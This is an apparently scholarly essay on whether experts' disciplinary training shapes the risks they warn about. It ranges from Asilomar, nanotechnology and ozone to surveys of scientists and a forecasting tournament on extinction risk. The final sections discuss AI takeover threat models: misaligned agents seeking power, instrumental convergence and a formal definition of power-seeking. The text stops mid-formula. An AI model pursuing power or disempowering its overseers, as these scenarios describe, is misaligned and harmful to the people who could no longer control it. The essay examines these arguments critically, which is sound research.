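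Trained incapacity can't explain this, since Baltimore saw the danger. Jurisdiction is a better explanation, because biologists could run safe laboratories themselves, whereas a discussion of weapons would have brought in generals and diplomats. Michigan Public (2025) reports that lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that others would step in if they didn't take the lead. Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, see a longer pattern in which American life scientists, until recently, used their authority to limit how far governments treated their work as a security problem.

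They weren't even the obvious experts on biohazards. Biochemists did many of the early experiments, and *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that they had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, wasn't at the meeting. Nor was anyone from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. One of its members said having a single leftist at a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up". Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who each wrote a history of the controversy, argue that the way the problem was defined also determined who was qualified to solve it. If the problem was containment, biologists were the natural people to ask.

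With hindsight the agenda looks badly chosen. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears of monstrous microbes "appear to have been greatly overstated". The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in biological weapons when the experts set that danger aside. They spent their time on the danger in their own laboratories, which turned out to be small, so the episode is a strong example for critics.

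Still, the narrow agenda produced rules that people could follow. The National Institutes of Health turned them into guidelines for every institution it funded, and private companies complied voluntarily. As biologists learned more, officials relaxed some of the rules and added others. The original caution was reasonable, because nobody had data in 1975 and loosening a rule is easier than recovering a microbe that has been released. Even Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells people who use insulin to be grateful for Asilomar, because insulin is now made by engineered microbes.

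A resolution on weapons probably wouldn't have stopped anyone. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting, and secretly violated it. A resolution might still have helped in smaller ways, for instance by making biologists more suspicious of military work. In 1980, the treaty's members agreed that the ban covered recombinant DNA.

Hurlbut (2025) makes a different complaint in *Taking responsibility*. He thinks the lasting idea from Asilomar was that scientists should govern themselves, which gave them autonomy for a while but eventually made people distrust them. An early sign of this distrust came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents, including Krimsky, to look into them. Involving outsiders didn't stop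 the research, which the board allowed with a few extra safeguards. The council had asked the board about public health, but the residents ended up discussing containment as well.

### Grey goo and toxic dust

Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at MIT, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If an assembler took a thousand seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough raw materials. Assemblers in an ordinary tank of chemicals would soon run out, but Drexler warned that a tougher replicator able to feed on living things could destroy the biosphere. People called this scenario "grey goo".

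In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the idea to a much larger audience with an essay in Wired, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines because they could all copy themselves, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Joy had spent most of his career on computer networks, where messages can also multiply out of control, and he made the connection himself in the essay.

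John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use information, replied within weeks. They argued that Joy had imagined technology advancing while society stayed the same, when governments, markets and protesters change a technology as it develops. One of their examples was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until public opposition checked it. This was an early form of the charge that critics now make against AI researchers. They say that technologists can describe in detail what a machine might do, but tend to forget the institutions that affect whether anyone builds it and how people use it.

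Joy had indeed written little about institutions, though he was asking for an institutional response. Modified food is also a limited comparison, because consumers had years to make up their minds about it. Joy worried about self-replicating machines because people might not have that long. Brown and Duguid had also found the answer in their own subject, having just published a book called *The Social Life of Information*.

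The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, questioned whether the machines were possible and gave two objections in Scientific American in 2001. An assembler would need to hold all the atoms around a chemical reaction to control it, but its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit. Atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that every living cell already contains molecular machines that build proteins. When the two men argued again in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want" and pointed out that the cell's machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

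Drexler thought in terms of machine parts and Smalley in terms of reactions, but we can't tell from their training which of them was right. Nobody has built an assembler in forty years, which favours Smalley but doesn't prove that it can't be done. Drexler also changed his warning. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators, and that deliberate misuse worried them more than an accident.

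While they argued, companies began to sell more ordinary products of nanotechnology, such as sunscreens containing very small particles and carbon nanotubes that strengthen other materials. Toxicologists wanted to know what would happen if people inhaled these materials. Very small particles have more surface for their weight than larger ones and can travel further into the body, so a substance that is harmless in lumps may be harmful as dust. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the field. They thought self-replicating machines were too remote to regulate and asked for research on particles.

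As part of that research, scientists in Edinburgh and elsewhere reported in 2008 that long carbon nanotubes caused the same kind of inflammation in mice as long asbestos fibres do. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

Like the visionaries, the toxicologists approached the risks from within their own field, and some of those who tested nanotubes had spent years on asbestos. Their advantage was that they had something to test. Regulators who wait for testable products will tend to find the dangers of things that already exist, and we can't infer from their findings about dust whether assemblers would be safe.

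### Synthetic biology and the question of skill

Synthetic biologists try to build living things from standard parts, much as electrical engineers build circuits. In *Governing through risk*, Hamilton describes a movement that emerged in the 2000s, mostly among American scientists and engineers, and aimed to make biology "simple to engineer", eventually for anyone with a good idea. Security experts concluded that this would include terrorists, and focused on who could get genetic information and the tools to use it.

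Kathleen Vogel, who studied laboratories and former weapons programmes, thought this left out most of the work. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by practising alongside someone who has it. In a 2014 article on the "myths" of synthetic biology, Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris similarly argued that professional biologists still found the work difficult and that easy biology was an aspiration rather than a fact. They also doubted that terrorists wanted biological weapons as much as security experts assumed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

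So the security experts had accepted the engineers' promotional claims. This is a good criticism, and it explains how a field's hopes and the fears about it can rest on the same mistake. But the criticism also fits the critics' own expertise, since tacit knowledge is a favourite subject of STS. Harry Collins made his name by studying it among physicists who were trying to copy a laser. The argument is also reassuring only about amateurs. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill.

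AI has reopened the dispute, because a chatbot might give a beginner some of the help that an experienced colleague would. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. Very few people in either group completed the main series. The AI group was no more likely to complete it, but did slightly better on most of the separate tasks. By contrast, AI models have helped novices a great deal with written biology questions, and by 2025 the best models outperformed most expert virologists on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment.

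Vogel and the others seem to have been right that good answers on paper don't directly lead to success in the laboratory. But people have evidently written down more laboratory know-how than one would expect if it were truly tacit. The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

### A warning that came true

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything, but Molina and Rowland realised that this also meant nothing near the ground would break them down. The gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes an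 oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would let more of it through and cause more skin cancer.

Probably only a chemist would have discovered the danger CFCs posed to ozone, and the evidence was thin because nobody had observed CFCs destroying any. Industry representatives called the idea speculative, and official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A critic in 1984 could have said that two chemists had imagined a catastrophe to fit their own expertise, and that their predictions were unreliable because the estimates kept changing.

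In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Measurements from aircraft in 1987 linked the loss to chlorine. Governments agreed the same year to cut CFCs, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

Molina and Rowland had also missed the reactions that the Antarctic loss depended on, which took place on the surface of particles in very cold polar clouds. They had considered only reactions between gases, so they expected the damage to be slower and less severe than it was.

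Similar methods produced a warning that has held up less well. In the 1970s, atmospheric models suggested that nuclear explosions would create nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Frankel and colleagues describe studies from 1973 and 1976 that looked for ozone loss after real nuclear tests and found no significant effect. The tests were much smaller than a full nuclear war, and a few researchers still think that even a regional war could do serious damage. But official concern faded, partly because of those measurements and partly because the superpowers cut their arsenals. Atmospheric chemists gave both warnings, so no one in 1975 could have used their profession to judge which one to believe.

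### How much can a few cases show?

People who write about old warnings usually choose them for a reason. Scholars interested in framing tend to study experts who framed something badly, while defenders of early warnings like to talk about ozone. Eden acknowledges this sort of limit, saying that comparing the United States with other countries is perhaps the most important extension of her research, and also the most difficult. She asked a few retired Russian generals how their side had treated fire and got no clear answer. If Soviet planners also left fire out, American ideas about precision bombing can't be the whole explanation.

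The neglect of fire shows that capable experts can leave out a large effect for decades, and the ozone case refutes any rule that specialists are wrong when they warn in the terms of their own field. But we can't infer from these cases how often experts go wrong, or whether they exaggerate risks more often than they understate them. To find out, someone would have to list warnings before knowing how they turned out, including those since forgotten, and then follow all of them.

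In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and judged that only four really were. Most of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists hadn't yet settled. This counts against the view that experts habitually raise false alarms. However, the list included only warnings that somebody had called false alarms, and other researchers might have sorted the unsettled cases differently. Hansen and Tickner also didn't examine whether each warning matched the training of the people who gave it, or whether experts from another field would have noticed a different danger.

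## Do scientists in different fields see different risks?

To test whether experts in different fields see different dangers, researchers can ask them all about the same topic. They have done this for nuclear waste, chemicals, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, and they did it for human extinction in 2022.

Even where scientists in different fields disagree, their training may not be the reason. Physicists and biologists also differ in who employs them, how they vote and how many of them are women, and any of these could affect how dangerous they think something is. None of these researchers followed people from before their training, so people who were already worried may have chosen different fields from those who weren't.

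### The people who build things and the people who check them

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports on a survey about nuclear waste, answered around 1990 by 1,011 scientists and engineers in Colorado and New Mexico. The life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than the physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't agreed to them.

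The differences between fields were statistically significant, but in a sample of a thousand even small differences can be. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same survey and provides a comparison for judging the size of these differences. On average, the scientists thought storing and transporting the waste carried "some risk", while the general public was closer to "a lot of risk". Sandia National Laboratories, a US government-owned laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, paid for the report.

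Whatever their field, scientists who worked for universities or for state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Politics seems to have mattered less than employer. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found no clear link between scientists' left-right views and their fear of nuclear waste after allowing for other attitudes.

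Their model didn't include gender. When Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) surveyed British toxicologists for *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high for 27 of 29 hazards, and the gap was especially large for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. If more of the life scientists in the American survey were women, as seems likely, gender could explain part of the difference between fields.

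These results also don't clearly support the charge. Physicists and engineers know the most about reactors, but they were less worried than the biologists. A critic could reply that biologists study what radiation does to living things, so they were the ones judging the danger by their own expertise. That's plausible, but it means we have to decide which field a danger belongs to before we can test the charge.

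Nanotechnology shows a similar pattern. Maria Powell interviewed 20 scientists at an American university for a study published in 2007. Most of those developing new nanotechnologies didn't think the technologies posed new or substantial risks, while most of those who might later study the health effects worried that they could.

*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of 404 American and Canadian experts. Of these, 180 developed nanomaterials, 121 studied their effects on health and the environment, and 103 worked for government agencies, mostly on regulation. Sixty-one percent of the developers said that the benefits of nanotechnology greatly outweighed its risks, compared with 44% of the health and environmental scientists and 28% of the government group. These percentages are of all respondents in each group, including those with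 no opinion.

The researchers also asked about 14 situations, such as making nanomaterials in a factory or using them in cosmetics. The developers gave the lowest risk ratings and the government experts the highest, but the three groups ranked the situations in much the same order. They disagreed more about how dangerous nanotechnology was in general than about which uses were the most dangerous. This counts against the idea that each field sees its own separate set of dangers, though all the questions were about one technology.

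The developers were also the most willing to give an opinion. When asked to weigh the risks against the benefits, 11% of them answered "don't know", compared with 16% of the health and environmental scientists and 23% of the government experts. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts more doubt among the people who make a technology. However, the government experts aren't the committed users MacKenzie had in mind, and some of them may have known too little about the benefits to compare them with the risks.

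### One profession, different employers

Toxicologists provide a cleaner test of self-interest, because they have similar training but very different employers. They often have to judge from experiments on rats and mice whether a chemical will harm people. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. They first published the survey in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus.

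One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Only 22% of the toxicologists in industry agreed, compared with 49% of those at universities and 53% of those in government.

The industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues that animal experiments in general predict effects on people, but less confident when the experiment had found cancer, a result that would be bad for their employers.

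Self-interest could explain this, but so could experience, since people in industry may have seen more misleading results from animal studies. Animals in these experiments often receive enormous doses, which can cause cancer by damaging tissue in ways that small doses don't. In the British survey, 86% of all toxicologists thought that animal studies overestimate the risk to humans for this sort of reason.

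The British survey also found a much smaller gap. Of the 312 toxicologists who replied, 30% of those in industry accepted the animal evidence on cancer, compared with 39% of those at universities. Women made up 38% of the university group but only 23% of the industry group, so gender may explain part of even this gap. Slovic and colleagues say that separating the causes will take further research. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports that the technical judgements of toxicologists in Canada varied with their employer, their gender and their broader views about society and technology, though only about 21 of the 150 people surveyed worked in industry.

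Toxicologists disagreed with one another despite sharing a profession. The British researchers showed them results for an unnamed chemical tested separately on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each experiment. An official American panel had already judged the same experiments, and only eight of the 312 toxicologists matched the panel on all four.

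### Training and money

Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, come closest to separating the effect of training from the effect of money. They interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists and had each one sort 36 statements about genetically modified crops, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each scientist could place only a few statements at the extremes, so they had to decide which mattered most. The researchers then looked for scientists who had sorted the statements similarly.

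Nearly everyone held one of two views. The cautious view was that ecosystems are too complicated for anyone to predict what genetically modified (GM) crops will do to them. The favourable view was that the crops are useful and pose no risks that ordinary crops don't. None of the 13 ecologists took the favourable view, compared with 22 of the 30 molecular biologists and all 11 people who worked in the GM industry.

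Those numbers don't separate the effect of training from the effect of industry money, since ten of the molecular biologists worked for the industry and none of the ecologists did. But among university scientists with only public funding, the published results show that seven of the ten molecular biologists took the favourable view and none of the 12 ecologists did, a difference that industry money can't explain.

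Funding also seems to matter. Fifteen of the 16 molecular biologists with any industry funding took the favourable view, compared with seven of the 14 who had only public funding. Age and gender made no significant difference, and the researchers didn't ask about politics.

This is the strongest evidence for the effect of training in any of these surveys, but the groups are tiny and the researchers didn't choose people at random. We also can't tell whether studying ecology makes people cautious or cautious people choose to study ecology. All four of the publicly funded molecular biologists who worked on risks at an independent foundation took the cautious view. The foundation may have hired them for that view, or they may have adopted it there.

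The survey also supports part of Sarewitz's argument about scientists who have their facts right but ask different questions. The two groups seldom held opposite views on a statement. More often, one felt strongly about it and the other didn't care much either way. The cautious scientists agreed most strongly that complicated ecosystems make the risk unpredictable, a statement on which the favourable group was almost neutral. But the groups did directly disagree on the important question of whether scientists know enough to judge the crops' environmental safety.

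### A general attitude to risk

Beaudrie and colleagues studied why some nanotechnology experts were more worried than others. Which of the three expert groups people belonged to explained only 3.9% of the variation in their ratings. Adding gender, education, date of degree, field and type of employer raised the total to 7.9%. Attitudes explained much more. The experts who worried most about nanotechnology tended to think its risks were new and uncertain, and to prefer cautious regulation.

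The best predictor was how dangerous the experts thought other technologies were. Those who gave high risk ratings to the ten things the researchers asked about, including nuclear power, vaccines, mobile phones and lead paint, usually rated nanotechnology as high risk too. With this measure included, the researchers' model explained 39% of the variation in nanotechnology ratings. They also tested social and political values, but left them out because they made no significant difference.

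Beaudrie and colleagues conclude that individual attitudes explain the differences better than group membership does. They note that group membership no longer made a significant difference once the model included people's backgrounds. But the model can't easily separate the effect of group membership from the effects of field and employer, because they overlapped so heavily. About 85% of the developers worked only in the physical sciences, and 97% of the third group worked for government.

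The 7.9% is more informative, since it includes all of these background differences at once. It suggests that an expert's field, employer and gender together are a poor guide to that expert's opinion. But training might also affect people's attitudes. Perhaps toxicologists spend years reading about harmful products and come to distrust technology in general. If so, part of the effect of training would appear in the model as an effect of attitude.

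Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and values influence scientists' judgements as well as the public's, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Nobody has much expertise in how humanity might go extinct, so we would expect these influences to matter even more in judgements about extinction.

### A tournament about the end of the world

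From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect careful estimates of such risks from 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. The rest were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change, and people who study existential risk in general.

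*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the teams. In the last, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

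The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median estimates for the period to 2100. In each of the first three rows, "experts" means specialists in that row's danger.

| Danger | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
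| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Each group of specialists thought its own danger was more likely than the superforecasters did, which at first sight is what the critics would predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the two sides were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the gap was much larger for engineered pathogens, where the specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was a hundred times higher. If such gaps reveal a professional bias, as the critics claim, then by this second measure biologists would be more biased than AI researchers.

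The superforecasters did not have careers in AI, but they also thought it was the most likely of the three to cause extinction. Their estimate for AI was about five times the one for nuclear weapons, though they were far less worried about AI than the AI specialists were. The figures for catastrophe support the critics better, since the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

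The charge doesn't fit climate scientists well. They study a danger that many people describe as a threat to human survival, but the tournament's climate experts reportedly gave extinction from climate change a very low probability.

### People who worry about everything

Participants in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. If people simply exaggerated the danger they had studied, we would expect specialists to give high estimates for their own subject and ordinary ones for the rest, so estimates for different dangers would be only weakly correlated. The strong correlation suggests that participants brought a general attitude toward risk, much as the nanotechnology experts seem to have done.

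That attitude could be a view about how fragile civilisation is, or a willingness to take unusual arguments seriously. It could also be a habit of choosing higher or lower numbers to express the same belief. For example, two people who both think extinction is "very unlikely" may write 1% and 0.001%.

The correlation doesn't rule out an effect of training. Someone might start with a high estimate for every danger and then raise the one for her own field a little further. Combining the tournament's experts and superforecasters also creates a statistical problem, because the experts gave higher estimates for most dangers. The combined figures would therefore show some correlation even if there were none within either group.

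A better test of the charge would compare AI specialists with nuclear and biological specialists on the same question, leaving out the superforecasters. The tournament allows this comparison, but some of its expert groups had only about 15 members. When estimates range from far below 1% to well above 10%, replacing two or three members of such a small group could change its median a lot.

### Who took part, and who stayed

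The organisers acknowledge that the experts who took part weren't a representative sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists discuss AI risk a lot, so some experts may have started worrying about it after attending one, or they may have attended because they were already worried.

This also makes it harder to compare fields. A nuclear specialist who goes to these meetups has probably heard the arguments about AI, and an AI specialist has probably heard the ones about pandemics. If members of the same community agree with each other more than with others in their own professions, the tournament's results will understate how much training matters elsewhere.

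But ties to effective altruism can't explain all of the estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century was about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. As a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out, the nuclear experts' 0.55% is more than five times Ord's figure, even though they were estimating only extinction. The AI experts' 3% is well below Ord's 10%. If these experts had just repeated what effective altruists believe, their answers would probably be closer to Ord's.

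About 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for extinction. Superforecasters already spend their spare time on forecasting tournaments, so joining this one was much less unusual for them. The reader proposed repeating the tournament with university researchers who work on unrelated subjects. If those researchers also gave high estimates, the experts' training would be a poor explanation for the experts' high estimates.

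Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument changed very few minds on either side, even though the organisers paid people to be persuasive. Some participants blamed the format, so the result may not mean that both sides were too attached to their beliefs to listen. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten most of the reasoning.

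The institute compared the participants who were most and least worried about AI and found that they agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term questions. They disagreed mainly about what would happen much later, where they had less evidence and no way to check their forecasts.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every danger. The organisers were testing whether this skill indicates good long-range forecasting, but nobody will know for decades. The superforecasters' record doesn't settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found them about as accurate overall as the experts on the tournament's short-term questions.

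Superforecasters have habits of their own. They earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where it usually works well to assume that little will change. When they apply that assumption to the rest of the century, they will tend to give low estimates of extinction risk.

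## Which parts of AI catastrophe scenarios are said to reflect their authors' training?

Critics say that the usual AI catastrophe scenario reflects what its authors studied. In that scenario, a company builds an AI system far more intelligent than people, perhaps with the help of earlier systems. The new system pursues a goal its makers didn't quite intend and gains so much power that nobody can stop it. The usual remedy is alignment research, technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want.

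The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has turned the story into an argument with six claims, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith claims that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents, he argues, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, their power will grow until humanity has lost control entirely, and this will be an existential catastrophe. At least this version of the story isn't only about software, since the claims about incentives and about which systems people will want to use concern companies and markets.

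### What 81 papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues looked for background assumptions in academic journals. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI along with phrases like "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that used phrases like "rogue AI". They found 233, removed 45 duplicates and dropped another 78 after reading the abstracts. They then rejected 29 of the remaining 110 that didn't meet their criteria, mainly a focus on existential risk. At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81.

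Many of these papers define AI by comparing it with people, often through games such as chess and Go. Many also refer to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Such claims are fair to criticise, but the standard scenario doesn't need a conscious machine, because a system that pursues a goal could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

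The researchers also found that calculations of probabilities and dates are very common, which they take as a sign of a reductionist worldview. But not all of the results are frightening. In one of the researchers' examples, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models make a catastrophe less likely, and suggest a figure of about 0.05%.

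The papers contain almost nothing about the chips, money and politics behind AI. This omission matters only if those conditions would change the conclusion, and they could either strengthen or weaken it. A shortage of chips would slow AI down, while states racing each other might skip safety tests.

Bareis and colleagues' search method helps explain the gap. They selected papers that used terms about extinction and runaway machines, so a study of who owns the data centres would rarely have qualified. They also searched only indexed journals, which excluded blogs, preprints and reports, including the one Carlsmith first wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics also make much of their case in blog posts and opinion pieces, so the search missed much of both sides of the debate. The researchers didn't count how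 many authors came from each field, so we can't tell whether the engineers made different assumptions from the philosophers.

They are also careless about who believes what. They say the investor Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but he is a prominent opponent of the idea. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he considers such arguments "unfounded speculation".

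### Intelligence and power

In most AI catastrophe scenarios, the most intelligent party ends up in charge. Academics and programmers might find this easy to believe because intelligence has helped them in their own careers. In his essay *Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave instead traces the fear of smarter machines to people's long history of using claims about intelligence to justify dominating others. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) adds that associating intelligence with the professional class has misdirected people's concerns about AI.

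The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made a similar complaint in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), which accuses the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. He attributes the ambitions of human despots to natural selection in one species of primate, and sees no reason why a machine should share them. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, suggests that if we had evolved from elephants we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead.

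Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Bostrom's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. A machine might then seek power without enjoying it, much as people save money without loving it. One reader of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was sad that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with this idea.

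Pinker's charge of projection doesn't address the main argument for AI risk, though it may well fit some films. Pinker also explains other people's beliefs with ideas from evolutionary psychology, which is his own subject. He gave other reasons for calm, including that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", but that claim proved badly wrong over the following decade.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, question whether intelligence decides which species survive. In the late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is a good argument against a natural hierarchy of species, but it isn't very comforting, because the plants killed other species by changing the environment without any intent to harm, which is roughly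 what people fear from a misaligned AI.

Their better argument is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep us alive. They accept that this would no longer hold if machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories without people. They think that is a long way off and that people would have many chances to intervene before then. So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly machines could take over physical work, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

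The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worries about existential risk himself, accepts that training influences such judgements. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that many economists don't find existential risk compelling because they have little feeling for the hidden potential of the physical world. Physicists, he says, often have poor intuitions about scarcity. He also cites Admiral William Leahy, who said of the atomic bomb project, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy's knowledge of ordinary explosives made him too confident. But Nielsen also says it's reasonable to demand more than an intuition. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they told him which materials would be fissionable and why.

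None of these authors compares people with different training to see who thinks intelligence brings power, so the link between training and this part of the scenario is mostly asserted. There is also some evidence against it. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) read 31 public texts on AI, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people who fear a catastrophe, and found that the texts often treat human and artificial intelligence as comparable. Bill Gates made the comparison hopefully, and Yoshua Bengio and other computer scientists made it as part of a warning. If optimists and pessimists share the assumption, it can't be what makes the pessimists afraid.

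### An agent with a goal

The link to training is much closer for the idea that AI will be an agent that maximises something. Economists and decision theorists describe a rational agent as one that ranks outcomes and chooses the action with the best expected result. Computer scientists use almost the same description when they train a system to maximise reward. Stuart Russell, who has warned about misaligned AI for years, co-wrote the standard textbook that teaches students to think of AI as the design of rational agents. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) complains that Bostrom and Russell reduce human and machine intelligence to game-theoretic models, which severely restricts what human thinking can do in their scenarios.

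The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has a different explanation for scenarios in which an AI pursues one goal without limit. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang suggests that technologists find this believable because their own companies already behave that way, growing as fast as they can and destroying their competitors. He thinks their fears are probably genuine but reflect an inability "to conceive of moderation as a virtue" rather than a real threat.

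In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that anybody can find such resemblances, joking that Watson and Crick imagined two molecules intertwining because they worked closely together. He also pointed out that the theory came from Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. This seriously weakens an explanation based on the habits of technology companies. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was mainly warning about capitalism, but Chiang also used the comparison to dismiss the fear of AI, and it doesn't support that.

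If anything, the comparison makes the danger more believable. Chiang used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could but never consider whether its plan was a good idea, and Andreessen calls this a contradiction. Alexander answers that people at Facebook know their users value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI might likewise understand what we want without caring about it.

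Thorstad treats what AI agents would want as a separate question, and he examines it without considering what anyone studied. He accepts that power would help with many goals. Money would help with most of his own goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful must also show that AI agents would want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

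Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. In a well-known paper from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

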